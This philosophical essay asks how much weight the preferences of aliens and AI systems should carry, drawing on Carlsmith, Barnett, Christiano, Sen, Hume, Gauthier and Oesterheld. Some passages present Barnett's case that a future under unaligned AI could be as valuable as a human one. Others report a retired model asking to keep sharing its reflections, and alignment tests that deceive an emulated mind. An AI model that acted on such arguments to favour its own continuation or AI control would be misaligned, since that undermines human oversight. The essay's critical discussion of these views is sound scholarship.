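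But her hesitation is only weak evidence. She may not believe that they feel nothing, or she may value the archives themselves, as she would a rainforest. Nobody has met a creature that plans centuries ahead and has no conscious experience, so we may be reacting to the people the example reminds us of.

The dispute also depends on what a desire is. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By that definition planners have desires, so they have a welfare according to the simplest desire-fulfilment theory. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini accept a similar conclusion in *AI Wellbeing*, arguing that some existing AI agents may have a welfare whether or not they are conscious. Smithies instead concludes that Stalnaker's definition must be wrong. Which of them is right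 depends on whether we should be more confident that unconscious beings have no welfare or that wanting is a disposition to act.

The miners would probably have to decide without knowing which kind of species they were dealing with. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, assume that a system merits moral consideration if our evidence leaves a non-negligible chance that it has moral interests of its own. Take the invented strengths used earlier, 50 for the species' wish, 2 for the ornaments and 40 for the hospital's need, and suppose there is only a 10% chance that the species' preferences count. Multiplying 50 by 10% gives 5, which still outweighs the ornaments but not the hospital. Awkwardly, the same method implies that if every chess program has a one-in-a-billion chance of mattering, enough chess programs would outweigh the hospital. But the miners don't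 need to count chances that small to think that ornaments don't justify a one-in-ten chance of wronging someone.

### Deserving protection and deserving support

Even if a species clearly matters, we may not want it to get everything it wants. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, distinguishes whether an AI is a moral patient, for example because it can suffer, from whether it has preferences that we would regard as good to satisfy. He thinks people who feel compassion for AI systems will tend to confuse the two, and conclude from the claim that we should care about an AI's welfare that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do.

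We can owe a being care without having reason to help it achieve its aims. A surgeon should give a would-be dictator an anaesthetic, but nobody should help him take over the country. Similarly, a human doctor should treat an adult Babyeater's broken leg without helping it to found new colonies. Conversely, a machine that felt nothing might want to fill empty planets with forests and music for others to enjoy. We could be delighted with its plans and still think we did it no wrong by switching it off.

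Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter more than its experiences for the long-run future, because a powerful AI would reshape so much of the universe to suit its preferences. He thinks comparing AI systems to corporations is just as accurate as comparing them to our children, and he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit. People who compare AI systems to their children are inclined to trust whatever the systems grow up to want. He also expects developers to be able to make AI systems seem very sympathetic, whether or not the systems deserve sympathy.

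He calls an AI a *good successor* if handing it the world would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what humans want. He thinks some alien minds that don't share human aims might pass this test, partly because of an argument about simulated civilisations that trade places. His best guess at the time was that handing the world to an AI with its own aims would, on average, recover about a quarter of the value that humans would lose by failing to build one that shared theirs. He thought more reflection could change this estimate to zero or to over 90%.

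A preference utilitarian can't separate the two properties so neatly, because she thinks it is always good in itself to satisfy a moral patient's preferences. She can still oppose the automated PepsiCo because its success would frustrate too many other preferences. The moon species' wish doesn't raise this problem, because it is for only one lifeless moon. We can grant it without approving of any plans the species may have for the rest of the galaxy.

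### A civilisation of paperclip makers

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett argues that even an AI civilisation with strange aims might be about as valuable as ours. He addresses mainly total utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible and don't care who has it.

1. For a utilitarian, a being matters if it is conscious or has preferences. It makes no difference whether its preferences resemble ours.
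2. AI systems that don't share human aims may well be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which machines could do too.
3. Conscious paperclip makers could get real satisfaction from making paperclips. Someone's wish for a luxury watch doesn't look much worthier than a wish for a paperclip, but we still think it is good for him to enjoy his watch.
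4. Most humans aren't utilitarians and show little interest in filling the universe with happy beings. AI systems that served human wishes might not do so either.
5. From a utilitarian standpoint, it is therefore unclear whether a future run by AI systems with their own aims would be worse than one run by humans.

Barnett thinks it would be very bad if an AI killed everyone now alive, and for that reason he supports work on making AI share human preferences. But he denies that the loss of the human species must make the universe worse in the long run.

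One of the commenters who disagreed most strongly with Barnett argued that people who try to create good lives can produce far more value than anyone produces as a by-product of doing something else. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources, and each unit spent on its ordinary wants produces 1 unit of happiness. Paperclip makers who spend everything this way produce 100. If humans spend 99 units in much the same way but use the last one to create the best lives they can, and that unit produces 1,000, their total is 1,099. Even a few altruists would then produce more value than everyone else's ordinary spending. Barnett replied that a being that makes itself intensely happy for selfish reasons adds just as much value as one that makes others happy. He also thought the AI systems might include altruists, since they would learn from human writing. The comparison therefore depends on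 which civilisation would have more people or machines who deliberately aim at something good, and neither side had much evidence about that.

Another commenter asked what anyone with definite values should expect from starting again with new minds. He imagined a million possible sets of values, of which humanity holds a thousand, including his own. An AI that served all of humanity's values equally would give his a weight of one in a thousand. If an AI instead picked a thousand sets at random, his would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included and would then get a weight of one in a thousand, so its expected weight is one in a million. Barnett pointed out that human values also change between generations, and that hardly anyone was a utilitarian five hundred years ago. The commenter agreed that this was a worry, but expected to share more values with future humans than with an AI.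 The commenter's model is a more exact version of David Mathers's point that humans are more likely than aliens to produce what humans value. The model is weaker if AI systems would pick up many of their values from us, because those values wouldn't be random.

The same commenter doubted that AI systems would feel pleasure and pain as readily as animals do. An animal learns and acts with the same brain, and its pains help it learn. When an AI is trained in the usual way, a separate process adjusts it to improve its score, and the AI never receives that score as something it could feel. If this difference matters, the paperclip makers could be planners that feel neither pleasure nor pain. A hedonist would then consider their civilisation worthless. A preference utilitarian might still count it, so she does not need Barnett's second step.

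Others thought that humans should stay in control for now, because they could hand over to AI systems later but couldn't reverse a handover. One added that anyone who shared Barnett's assumptions should campaign for people to hand most resources to an AI whose moral views they could all accept as reasonable, instead of welcoming whatever AI came along. Barnett answered that waiting isn't neutral, since it favours human values and people will go on dying of old age in the meantime. Those deaths do count against waiting, but they are a harm to humans who are alive today and don't show that the paperclip makers' future would be as good as ours.

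### What AI systems say they want

Bradley and Saad argue that making AI systems safe could easily involve mistreating them, if they can be mistreated at all. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain whose makers want her to share human aims. The makers test her by deceiving her about whether she has escaped, erase her memories when she makes the wrong choice, and delete many copies of her. They could also shape her until she agreed to all of this, but her consent would then be a product of the treatment it was supposed to justify. Bradley and Saad list ten such wrongs and think that some of them also threaten more familiar kinds of AI. They think developers should delay creating such systems until someone has worked out how to make them safe without wronging them, which they don't claim is impossible.

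Developers have begun to ask their models what they want. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record any preferences they express about future models, though it didn't promise to act on them. In early 2026 it went further with Claude Opus 3, a retired model that had said it was interested in continuing to share its reflections. Anthropic kept the model available to paying users and gave it a blog. Such statements may not express preferences at all. A language model learns from human writing, in which characters who face an ending often ask for more time, and its developers then train it to talk about itself in particular ways. A model might therefore say that it is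 content, or that it isn't, without having any preference about its situation. The evidence would be stronger if a model kept the same preference however people phrased the question, and gave up something else to get what it said it wanted. But a planner without feelings could do both, so even a model that passed every such test might feel nothing about being retired.

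## Leaving others to live by preferences we do not share

Anthropic could keep a retired model available because the model seemed to want it, even if no one at the company shared the model's aims. People often treat one another this way. A man who can't stand the bagpipes may still think his neighbour's love of them is a reason to let her play. Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, argues that we should treat minds with strange values in much the same way. Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer, and Carlsmith thinks people who worry about such machines sometimes talk as if humans were just like them, except that we would rather fill the universe with something better than paperclips.

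### Giving weight to a wish without sharing it

By niceness, Carlsmith mainly means responding directly to others' preferences. He thinks aliens' wish not to be killed is in itself a reason not to kill them, regardless of whether their deaths would make the universe worse. He also thinks that nice people help others in the ways those others want when doing so requires little sacrifice, and that they don't enslave or oppress anyone. But they don't have to adopt the aims they make room for.

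Carlsmith takes an example from an interview in which Yudkowsky asks the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer that belongs to very slow-moving aliens. The aliens practise something like factory farming, which Fridman would want to stop. Yudkowsky accepts that Fridman is nice, and so wouldn't just slaughter the aliens while escaping. If Fridman cared only about arranging matter in the best possible pattern, he wouldn't have this scruple, because existing creatures are very unlikely to be in that pattern.

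This also explains how Carlsmith can reject pure preference utilitarianism and still count other beings' preferences directly. A pure preference utilitarian tries to want only what others want, which is why possible people, paperclip maximizers and sadists cause her so much trouble. Someone who also has values of her own can deal with them more easily. She needn't obey the preferences of minds that nobody has made, because she isn't dealing with those minds. She can let a paperclip maximizer keep its paperclips without giving it the galaxy. She can refuse to let a stranger be tormented, however many sadists want it, because she hates cruelty and the stranger wants to be left alone.

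She loses a rule for weighing these considerations against one another. Preference utilitarians have great difficulty finding a common unit, but they know what they would do if they had one. Carlsmith admits he has no settled ethic to offer, and he doesn't say how much an alien's wish should count against a human's.

### Meddling preferences

Carlsmith imagines a group of people who appeared in the 1960s and mainly want to make paperclips. They obey the law, treat everyone kindly and keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens. The richer ones own warehouses. Their neighbours may find this baffling, but they also live near people who collect stamps, listen to noise music or watch bad television while drunk, and they don't think they have the right to stop any of it.

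Carlsmith uses the term *meddling preference* for a preference about what others do within a space that is properly theirs, such as a house, a body or a country. Wishing that the paperclip makers would do something better with their own gardens is an example. Wanting nobody to steal the neighbours' paperclips isn't meddling, because it is a wish for people to respect the boundary of the neighbours' space.

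Boundaries between people do not depend on how strongly each of them wants something. Suppose Jim hardly cares whether he watches television tonight, while his sister can't bear him wasting another evening. If only strength mattered, she should switch the television off. Most people would say the evening is Jim's, so she may try to talk him out of it but may not cut the cable.

Carlsmith applies this to a whole civilisation. Suppose Fridman woke up among peaceful aliens who spend everything they have on paperclips. They don't suffer, but they are rarely happy. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that even if Fridman could take over their government and make their factories produce something more fun, he should mostly leave them alone and perhaps have his fun on another planet. A utilitarian would object that the factories could be producing billions of happy lives. The same objection applies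 to Jim's evenings, so anyone who finds it decisive in the aliens' case should also be willing to reorganise a good deal of human life.

Carlsmith is unusually open to tolerating even minds that may feel nothing. He imagines aliens with their own theory of which minds matter, who decide that humans lack the right internal set-up and so aren't "schmonscious". We would think this a poor excuse for depriving us of basic rights. Someone who is sure that consciousness is what matters can reply that the aliens would be wrong to deny rights to us, but we would not be wrong to deny them to unconscious planners. That reply requires more confidence in our idea of consciousness than Carlsmith has.

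### Two readers and one book

The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that letting each person decide their own affairs can clash with what everybody wants. The paper starts from the complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you would rather have pink walls than white, society should let you have them, even if most people would prefer yours to be white.

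Sen's example concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two possible readers, whom Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) calls Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even more pleased if Prude had to.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
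|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A planner who wants to respect both of them might reason as follows.

1. It is up to Prude whether he reads a book or nobody does. He would rather nobody did, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. It is up to Lewd whether he reads a book or nobody does. He would rather read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
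3. The ranking is therefore Lewd, then nobody, then Prude, and Lewd should get the book.
4. But Prude and Lewd would both rather that Prude had it, so "Prude" should rank above "Lewd".

The ranking now goes round in a circle, and whichever outcome the planner chooses, another ranks above it. Sen's theorem generalises the example. No rule for ranking outcomes can do all of the following and always leave at least one outcome that nothing else beats:

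- work for every possible set of individual preferences;
- rank A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B, a requirement named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto;
- give at least two individuals a sphere, which may be as small as a single pair of outcomes between which their own preference decides.

We can replace the readers with two species. Suppose aliens think music is filthy, humans think it is wonderful, and there is one machine that can fill a planet with it. The aliens would prefer that nobody have the machine, but would rather have it themselves than let humans enjoy it. Humans would rather have the machine than leave it unused, but would most like the aliens to have it, because they think the aliens need it more. If each species decides for its own planet, the music plays on Earth, although both would prefer that it play on the aliens' planet.

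This would be awkward for the machine Muehlhauser imagined, which was to act on every creature's wishes. Harsanyi's weighted sum always ranks A above B if everyone prefers A to B. A machine that followed such a sum could therefore never let humans play music on Earth, whatever positive weights it used. It would either force music on a species that hates it or silence a species that loves it. To leave both planets alone, it would have to disregard some of what both species want.

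The problem comes from meddling preferences, which are preferences about what happens on the other species' planet. If each species cared only about its own planet, the aliens wouldn't mind whether humans played music or nobody did, and humans would want the machine. Letting humans have it would then give both species everything they wanted.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people might give up a right when insisting on it would leave them worse off. The aliens know that humans will use the machine if they refuse it, and they would like that even less, so they might agree to take it. This restores the unanimous preference, but the aliens would be listening to music they detest to keep it from humans, and somebody would have to check that they didn't turn it off. Others have hoped to escape Sen's paradox by making more realistic assumptions. The philosopher Zamora Bonilla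 reports that Chung proved in 2019 that rights can still conflict with unanimous preferences under such assumptions.

Sen thought that liberty might ultimately depend less on rules for collective choice than on people coming to value one another's freedom to make personal choices. This is close to what Carlsmith means by niceness. Members of a nice species might still wish that the aliens liked music, but they wouldn't want anyone to act on that wish.

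### Who owns an uninhabited moon?

We can't tell whether a preference is meddling until we know who owns the thing it concerns. If the moon belongs to the species that wants it intact, then mining it is theft. If it belongs to humans, the species is meddling, as a stranger would be who objected to the color of someone else's walls. If it belongs to nobody, the species and the miners are competing for it.

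Human ideas about property weren't designed for sharing the universe with another intelligent species. John Locke held that people come to own unowned things by working on them, as long as they leave enough that is just as good for others. Robert Nozick asked whether a private astronaut who cleared a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the entire uninhabited universe. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim a moon as territory and calls the use of space "the province of all mankind", but only human states are parties to it.

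Locke's rule also favours the miners in a way that is hard to defend. They can acquire the moon by digging it up, but a species that wants it untouched can't work on it without spoiling it. A human conservationist who buys a wood to leave it alone owns it as fully as a logger would. But wanting something can't be enough to own it, or a species could acquire the whole sky just by wanting it. The aliens we imagined earlier, who had spent ten thousand years steering comets away from the moon, would have a much better claim than a species that had only admired it through a telescope.

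Suppose nobody owns the moon. Carlsmith compares a contest over unowned things to two countries racing to settle empty land, which he thinks is very different from repelling an invader. He also says that distant galaxies aren't "ours" in any meaningful sense, even though some people speak of humanity's "cosmic endowment". The miners would therefore do the species no violence by getting there first. But the species' wish still counts for something, even about things it doesn't own, because niceness includes helping others when doing so takes little sacrifice. Going without ornaments is a very small sacrifice, but going without metal that a hospital needs is not. This view therefore seems to support mining for the hospital but not for ornaments, which is the compromise many people would reach without any theory.

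### When the paperclip makers are rich

Carlsmith supposes that his human paperclip makers grow beyond a small group. They are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and they come to control most of the world's wealth through honest trade. Everyone else keeps ample property and is better off than before, but most of the resources of the future will go into paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. He would much rather have joy, beauty and love, and he accepts that a world where everyone respects every boundary could still end up without any of them. But he distinguishes competing with people who want something different from attacking them for wanting it. If we let more differences in values justify force, we should expect more fighting, unless everybody ends up with the same values.

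It is less clear whether others may tax the paperclip makers. Carlsmith asks whether we could take resources from rich ones to help the "multitudes of poor staple-maximizers", and leaves the question open. The usual argument for redistribution is that an extra thousand pounds means less to a millionaire than to someone who can't pay the rent. This doesn't work for maximizers, who want the billionth paperclip or staple as much as the first. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has a thousand tonnes of steel, a staple maximizer has one tonne, and each cares equally about every tonne. If we move four hundred tonnes from the first to the second, one loses exactly what the other gains. We might still think an equal division was fairer, but we couldn't justify it by saying that it satisfied more preferences.

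The case for a tax is stronger if the money goes to people who need food or medicine. Scanlon's judgement that a decent diet is more urgent than a monument would support it, since a warehouse of paperclips seems closer to a monument than to food. The case is also stronger if the tax takes a fifth of everyone's steel, whatever they make with it, than if it falls on paperclips alone because voters find them pointless. The second tax just enforces a meddling preference. Nozick, who thought taxing earnings was on a par with forced labour, would object to both taxes. But warehouse owners rely on courts and police, and somebody has to pay for those.

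Yudkowsky wanted CEV to consult all living humans, partly because it would be unfair for a few programmers to have the power to decide everyone's future. Carlsmith thinks that if intelligent AI systems with moral standing already live among us when someone builds a machine to implement CEV, fairness plausibly requires it to consult them too. Leaving them out because they aren't human would be speciesism. If we left them out because their values would make the future worse by our standards, the same reasoning would exclude many humans, and in the end perhaps everyone except the programmers.

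### Harm inside a sphere

People may not torture a child in the privacy of their own home, and Carlsmith thinks the same will apply to abusing digital minds they create on their own computers. He observes that when we feel entitled to cross a boundary, it is often because someone inside is violating another boundary. A child's body isn't part of the parents' sphere. This is why the Babyeaters are so different from the peaceful paperclip makers, although humans dislike what both do.

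Even so, we can have a good reason to intervene without knowing how to do it. In *Three Worlds Collide*, which Yudkowsky wrote partly to illustrate his views on metaethics, the human crew can't find a decent plan. Their ship is stronger, and one officer wants to destroy the Babyeaters' vessel and send an army to rescue the children. Another asks what will happen when those children grow up and want to eat their own. If humans altered the species to have one child at a time, its members would loathe themselves for having none to eat. If humans persuaded the adults that they had done wrong, the adults would exterminate themselves, because they have no concept of forgiveness. The Babyeaters send a carefully composed argument that humans should eat their own children, since it would speed up human evolution.

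Then a third species arrives, the Super Happy People, with technology far beyond that of the other two. They have abolished pain among themselves, and they feel the suffering of others as their own. They are horrified by the Babyeaters, but also by humans letting their children suffer. When the human captain protests that humans have chosen to live with pain, the Super Happy spokeswoman answers that the children haven't chosen it and "only call for it to stop". The human crew had said much the same about the Babyeaters' children.

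The Super Happy People propose a compromise. The Babyeaters will eat their young before the young become conscious, and humans will give up bodily pain, embarrassment and unhappy love. In return, the Super Happy People will learn to enjoy art and humour, and both they and the humans will start producing extra infants and eating them before the infants can feel anything. The captain admits that this is more generous than anything humans had planned to offer the Babyeaters. When the Babyeaters refuse, the Super Happy People destroy their ship.

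Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the first, humans accept the bargain, and many kill themselves before the change comes. In the second, an officer stuns the captain, and the crew blow up the star of a human colony to cut the rest of humanity off from the Super Happy People. The colony has about fifteen billion people, and there is time to evacuate only some of them. The crew could have cut humanity off with fewer deaths by destroying the star where the three species met, but nobody could then have reached the Babyeaters' children.

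The story makes it hard to rely on the principle that we may intervene wherever a practice is horrible enough by our standards, because anyone who does so has to accept that a stronger species may find us horrible too. But the story doesn't show that the two interventions are equally justified. The Babyeaters' children die in agony and get nothing in return, while a human child who breaks a finger usually grows up to have a life they are glad of. The appeal to children also covers only part of what the Super Happy People demand. It might justify giving injured children better painkillers, but not curing adults of embarrassment and heartbreak after they have thought about it and refused.

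So intervention seems easiest to defend when it protects someone who doesn't consent, prevents a grave harm and leaves the rest of a way of life alone. Carlsmith notes with approval that Yudkowsky's humans look for ways to save the children and still preserve the Babyeaters' culture. This may be impossible, because the Babyeaters built their ideas of honour, friendship and goodness around the sacrifice of their young. Limiting the intervention to what is necessary would be little comfort to them, since they would still think we were taking everything.

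### Is niceness just another human value?

Yudkowsky suspects that niceness is unique to humans, or at least to evolved creatures. Someone could therefore object that when we leave the paperclip makers in peace, we are only arranging the universe to suit human taste, as they would arrange it to suit theirs. Carlsmith accepts part of this objection. He says niceness isn't a "neutral arbiter", and he doesn't expect all intelligent beings to converge on it.

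Niceness is a human value, but it doesn't follow that it is on a level with a taste for paperclips. The Routleys' point about human valuers applies here too, since a value can be ours without being about us. Niceness also leaves room for values that aren't human. If two maximizers meet, the stronger will use the weaker one's planet for its own purposes, whereas two nice species will each keep their own planet, however strange they find each other.

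Leaving each species to live by its own preferences at home doesn't accommodate all preferences equally. A species that most wants silence throughout the universe would get it only at home. It might complain that humans had sided with species that play music, and we couldn't prove it wrong from premises it already accepts. We could reply that granting its wish would take something away from every other species in their own homes, which playing music at home does not do. That difference is a reason for someone who already cares about what others want.

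An internalist will add that Ruth's reason is still derivative. That may be true, but if someone asks her why she wants to spare the moon, she will talk about the species and what it wants, not about her own good nature. Victor doesn't care what the species wants, and nothing in Carlsmith's essay would make him care. He might still leave others alone, but only for as long as doing so benefited him.

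## Reasons that come from bargaining and cooperation

Even Victor would want to know what aliens wanted if they could sell us medicine or destroy our mines. His reason would be derivative, whereas Carlsmith's niceness doesn't depend on getting anything in return. Some philosophers think justice arises from bargains that benefit both sides, and a few writers argue that cooperation can give us reasons to help species we will never meet.

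### A species too weak to resist

In his second *Enquiry* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined a rational species that lived among us but was so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently. But we would have no duties of justice to them, and they could own nothing that we wanted for ourselves, so only our kindness would protect them.

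Hume believes that rules of property exist only where they are useful. Nobody owns the air, because there is enough for everyone. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will keep them afloat without asking whose it is. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are fairly scarce and people fairly selfish, so everyone gains if they all leave one another's things alone. But the strong lose nothing by taking from creatures that can't fight back, so Hume thinks rules against it would serve no purpose.

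We also have no dealings with the moon species, which is a second reason it falls outside justice. Hume says that if several families form a society cut off from all others, its rules of justice don't apply beyond its borders. He adds that if separate societies begin to trade, justice expands to cover them all. Trade with the moon species would therefore change what we owed it, even if its preferences stayed the same.

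The laws of humanity would still apply, but Hume uses "humanity" to mean compassion and kindness, which Ruth has and Victor lacks. It is also doubtful whether digging up a distant moon counts as treating anyone roughly.

Hume says that animals are plainly in the position of his weak species. He adds that the Europeans' great superiority over the people he calls Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, and that Europeans then threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests he thought the Europeans were mistaken. People who want someone else's land have a motive to exaggerate how helpless its owners are. But if the owners really were helpless, Hume's theory would imply that taking their land was cruel but not unjust. Many readers will find this hard to accept, because helpless people seem to need justice most.

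### Bargains and objections

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) bases a theory of morality on mutual advantage. Suppose a human crew lends its drill to an alien crew in June, and the aliens promise to lend their pump in July. By July the aliens have used the drill and would do better to keep the pump. Gauthier argues that it is still rational to be a *constrained maximizer*, who keeps such bargains with others disposed to do the same. If others can tell, at least roughly, what sort of agent they are dealing with, agents who cheat whenever it benefits them will get fewer offers.

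On this theory, it doesn't matter how strange the other party is, as long as it has something to offer. A paperclip maximizer that kept its bargains could take full part in morality, even if it felt nothing and cared for nobody. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. The moon species does too, because it can neither reward us for restraint nor punish us for mining. Gauthier also forbids people to better themselves through dealings that leave others worse off, but he defends this rule as one that rational agents accept in order to cooperate. Nobody expects to cooperate with the moon species, so its wish, however strong, gives Victor no reason to hold back.

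Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) bases morality on a different kind of agreement. In his version of contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare the burden it would place on them with the burdens the alternatives would place on other people. This theory protects the weak, because a slave with no hope of rebelling has as good an objection to slavery as one who could burn down the plantation.

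Scanlon's view may not protect every kind of alien. In an earlier essay, *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), he suggested three conditions for a being to count morally. Things must be able to go better or worse for it, its good must be similar enough to ours to allow comparison, and there must be something it is like to be that being. A weak species with feelings could meet all three, but a species that plans without being conscious would fail the last. The second condition could exclude a species so unlike us that we couldn't tell whether losing the moon would be comparable to a minor human loss or a serious one.

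The moon species might reasonably reject a principle that allowed people to destroy, for the sake of a few ornaments, whatever others had built their lives around. Its objection would be weaker if it had only a passing wish about the moon. Scanlon thinks people's objections must concern what a principle would mean for them, so it wouldn't be enough for the species to say that the moon was valuable in itself.

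Victor can ask why he should care whether anyone could reject his principles. Scanlon thinks we have good reason to want to be able to justify ourselves to others, but Victor doesn't want this. Gauthier can offer him a reason he would recognise, but it is a reason to respect only those who can benefit him.

### Lives against paperclips

Bargaining is harder when neither side can make the other keep its word. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an extreme example. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that humans can't produce without working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which wants the substance for paperclips. The two sides have never met and will never meet again. Each has one chance to seize extra for itself, but doing so destroys some of the supply.

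| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | No lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Defecting here means seizing extra. Whatever the other side does, humans save a billion more lives by defecting, and the paperclip maximizer gains one more paperclip. But both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

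In the usual version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners must decide whether to betray each other. Yudkowsky thinks readers can't help sympathizing with the other prisoner, so they don't really want to betray him. He thinks they wouldn't mind betraying an unfeeling machine that would trade a billion lives for a couple of paperclips. A reader who taught game theory objected that the payoffs are supposed to reflect everything the players care about, including sympathy. Yudkowsky replied that telling students this has little effect until they see an example in which they actually want to betray the other player.

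Another reader worked out that the dilemma disappears if both players give each other's payoffs as much weight as their own, because they then rank the outcomes in the same order. If the human player and the maximizer's player were both preference utilitarians who put lives and paperclips on a common scale, both would look for the highest total. The dilemma arises for players who give each other's preferences less weight than their own.

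Yudkowsky left open what humans should do. When readers took him to favour defecting, he answered that he hadn't said he would defect.

### If the other side chooses as we do

We may have reason to cooperate if the maximizer thinks about such choices much as we do. If *q* is the probability that it chooses whatever we choose, we can calculate how many billions of lives to expect from each choice.

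- If we cooperate, there is a probability *q* that the maximizer does too and we save 2. Otherwise we save none. The expected number is 2*q*.
- If we defect, there is a probability *q* that the maximizer does too and we save 1. Otherwise we save 3. The expected number is *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*.

Cooperating is better if 2*q* is greater than 3 − 2*q*, that is, if *q* is more than 0.75. If *q* is 0.9, we can expect to save 1.8 billion people by cooperating and 1.2 billion by defecting. If *q* is 0.6, these figures are reversed.

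*Evidential decision theorists* accept this calculation because they judge an act by what they should expect to happen given that they do it. *Causal decision theorists* judge an act by what it brings about, and our choice doesn't affect what the maximizer does. Suppose the maximizer cooperates with probability *r*, whatever we do. Cooperating then saves 2*r* billion on average, while defecting saves 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r* billion. Defecting saves a billion more whatever *r* is, so causal theorists defect.

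In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld defends cooperating with sufficiently similar opponents. He adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in which each of twenty players can either give every other player $2 or take $5 for herself. If they all give, each gets $38, and if they all take, each gets $5. Suppose the players are exact copies of one person in the same situation. They must all make the same choice, so each gets either $38 or $5, and it seems foolish to take the $5. Hofstadter called cooperating on these grounds *superrationality*. When he tried a similar game on twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen chose not to cooperate.

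Causal theorists reply that an action can be evidence of an outcome without affecting it. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, while chewing gum slightly protects against the abscesses. Chewing gum is then a sign that someone will fall ill, but it would be silly to give it up for that reason. Oesterheld answers that the gene causes both the chewing and the illness, whereas two similar reasoners reach the same answer because they are working through the same problem. Hofstadter had likewise said that schoolchildren work out the answer to a division problem rather than choose it. Oesterheld adds that someone who stops chewing because of an argument about evidence learns little about whether she has the gene.

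His answer seems good for exact copies, but less clearly so for a human and a paperclip maximizer, who might consider the same argument and draw different conclusions. For *q* to be high, they have to think alike about dilemmas of this kind, though they needn't share any values, since agents with very different goals can make decisions by the same method.

No experiment could settle the dispute, because if someone cooperates with her copy and does well, a causal theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that she could have had more by defecting. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle dividing the two theories, and about 20% gave the evidential answer.

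Some people seem to cooperate only while the other player's choice is unknown. In one experiment, 97% defected after learning that the other player had defected, and 84% after learning that the other had cooperated, but only 63% defected when they didn't know. Evidential reasoning would explain this, because a player's own choice is no longer useful evidence once the other player's choice is known, but the usual explanation is that people are confused.

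### Species we can never meet

This kind of cooperation requires no contact, so Oesterheld extends it to the whole universe. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The universe is probably so large that it contains a great many civilisations we could never affect or hear from.
2. Some of their members reason about cooperation as we do but want different things.
3. Some of them care about what happens far away, including here.
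4. Agents can sometimes do a great deal for others' aims at little cost to their own.
5. If we do this for them, it is evidence that agents who reason like us are doing it too, and some of them will be in a position to advance our aims.
6. We therefore have a reason to take their aims into account.

In Oesterheld's example, a woman cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a place where hardly any is left. She can remove one unit of it, or she can do something worth a hundred units to distant agents who value art and discovery. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of art and misery, and could relieve much of the misery with little sacrifice. If they reason alike, the woman's choice to help is evidence that the art lover will help too.

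The agents who help her can be different from the ones she helps. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people, each of whom can either give the next person $5 or take $2. Nobody can repay the person before them. But if they all reason alike and don't know their places in the line, someone who gives can expect that the person before her probably gave too.

This leads to a very different answer from Hume's about weak species. Oesterheld describes a powerful civilisation that discovers a primitive, poorly defended one. Advisers to the powerful civilisation's leader recommend destroying the primitive one and taking its resources. Oesterheld thinks the leader has good reason to ignore them, because if other civilisations reason similarly, sparing the weaker one is evidence that stronger civilisations will spare the leader's own.

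The argument is weaker if everyone knows their position in line. The first person has nobody before her, so she does better to take the $2. The second can work this out and take the money too, and so on down the line. A species that knew it was the strongest anywhere would be like the first person. Oesterheld thinks it could still have reason to cooperate if it followed the policy it would have committed itself to before learning its position. Someone who rejects that idea will say that the strongest species has nothing to gain by following that policy.

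### Trading places with simulated civilisations

Paul Christiano, who asked which AI systems would make good successors to humanity, also considered cooperation between civilisations that never meet. He called his argument "completely insane" and said the plan in it was hopelessly impractical as a way to build an AI.

Suppose a civilisation is afraid of building an AI that will destroy it, so it instead simulates the evolution of life until a species nearly as advanced as itself appears. It then shows that species the real world and hands over control. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

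A selfish civilisation could accept a new world without giving up its old one. Other civilisations could prevent this by testing simulated species and releasing only those that would themselves hand over control. If only one species in ten passed, they would have to run about ten simulations to find one. This would take more computation, but the plan would still work.

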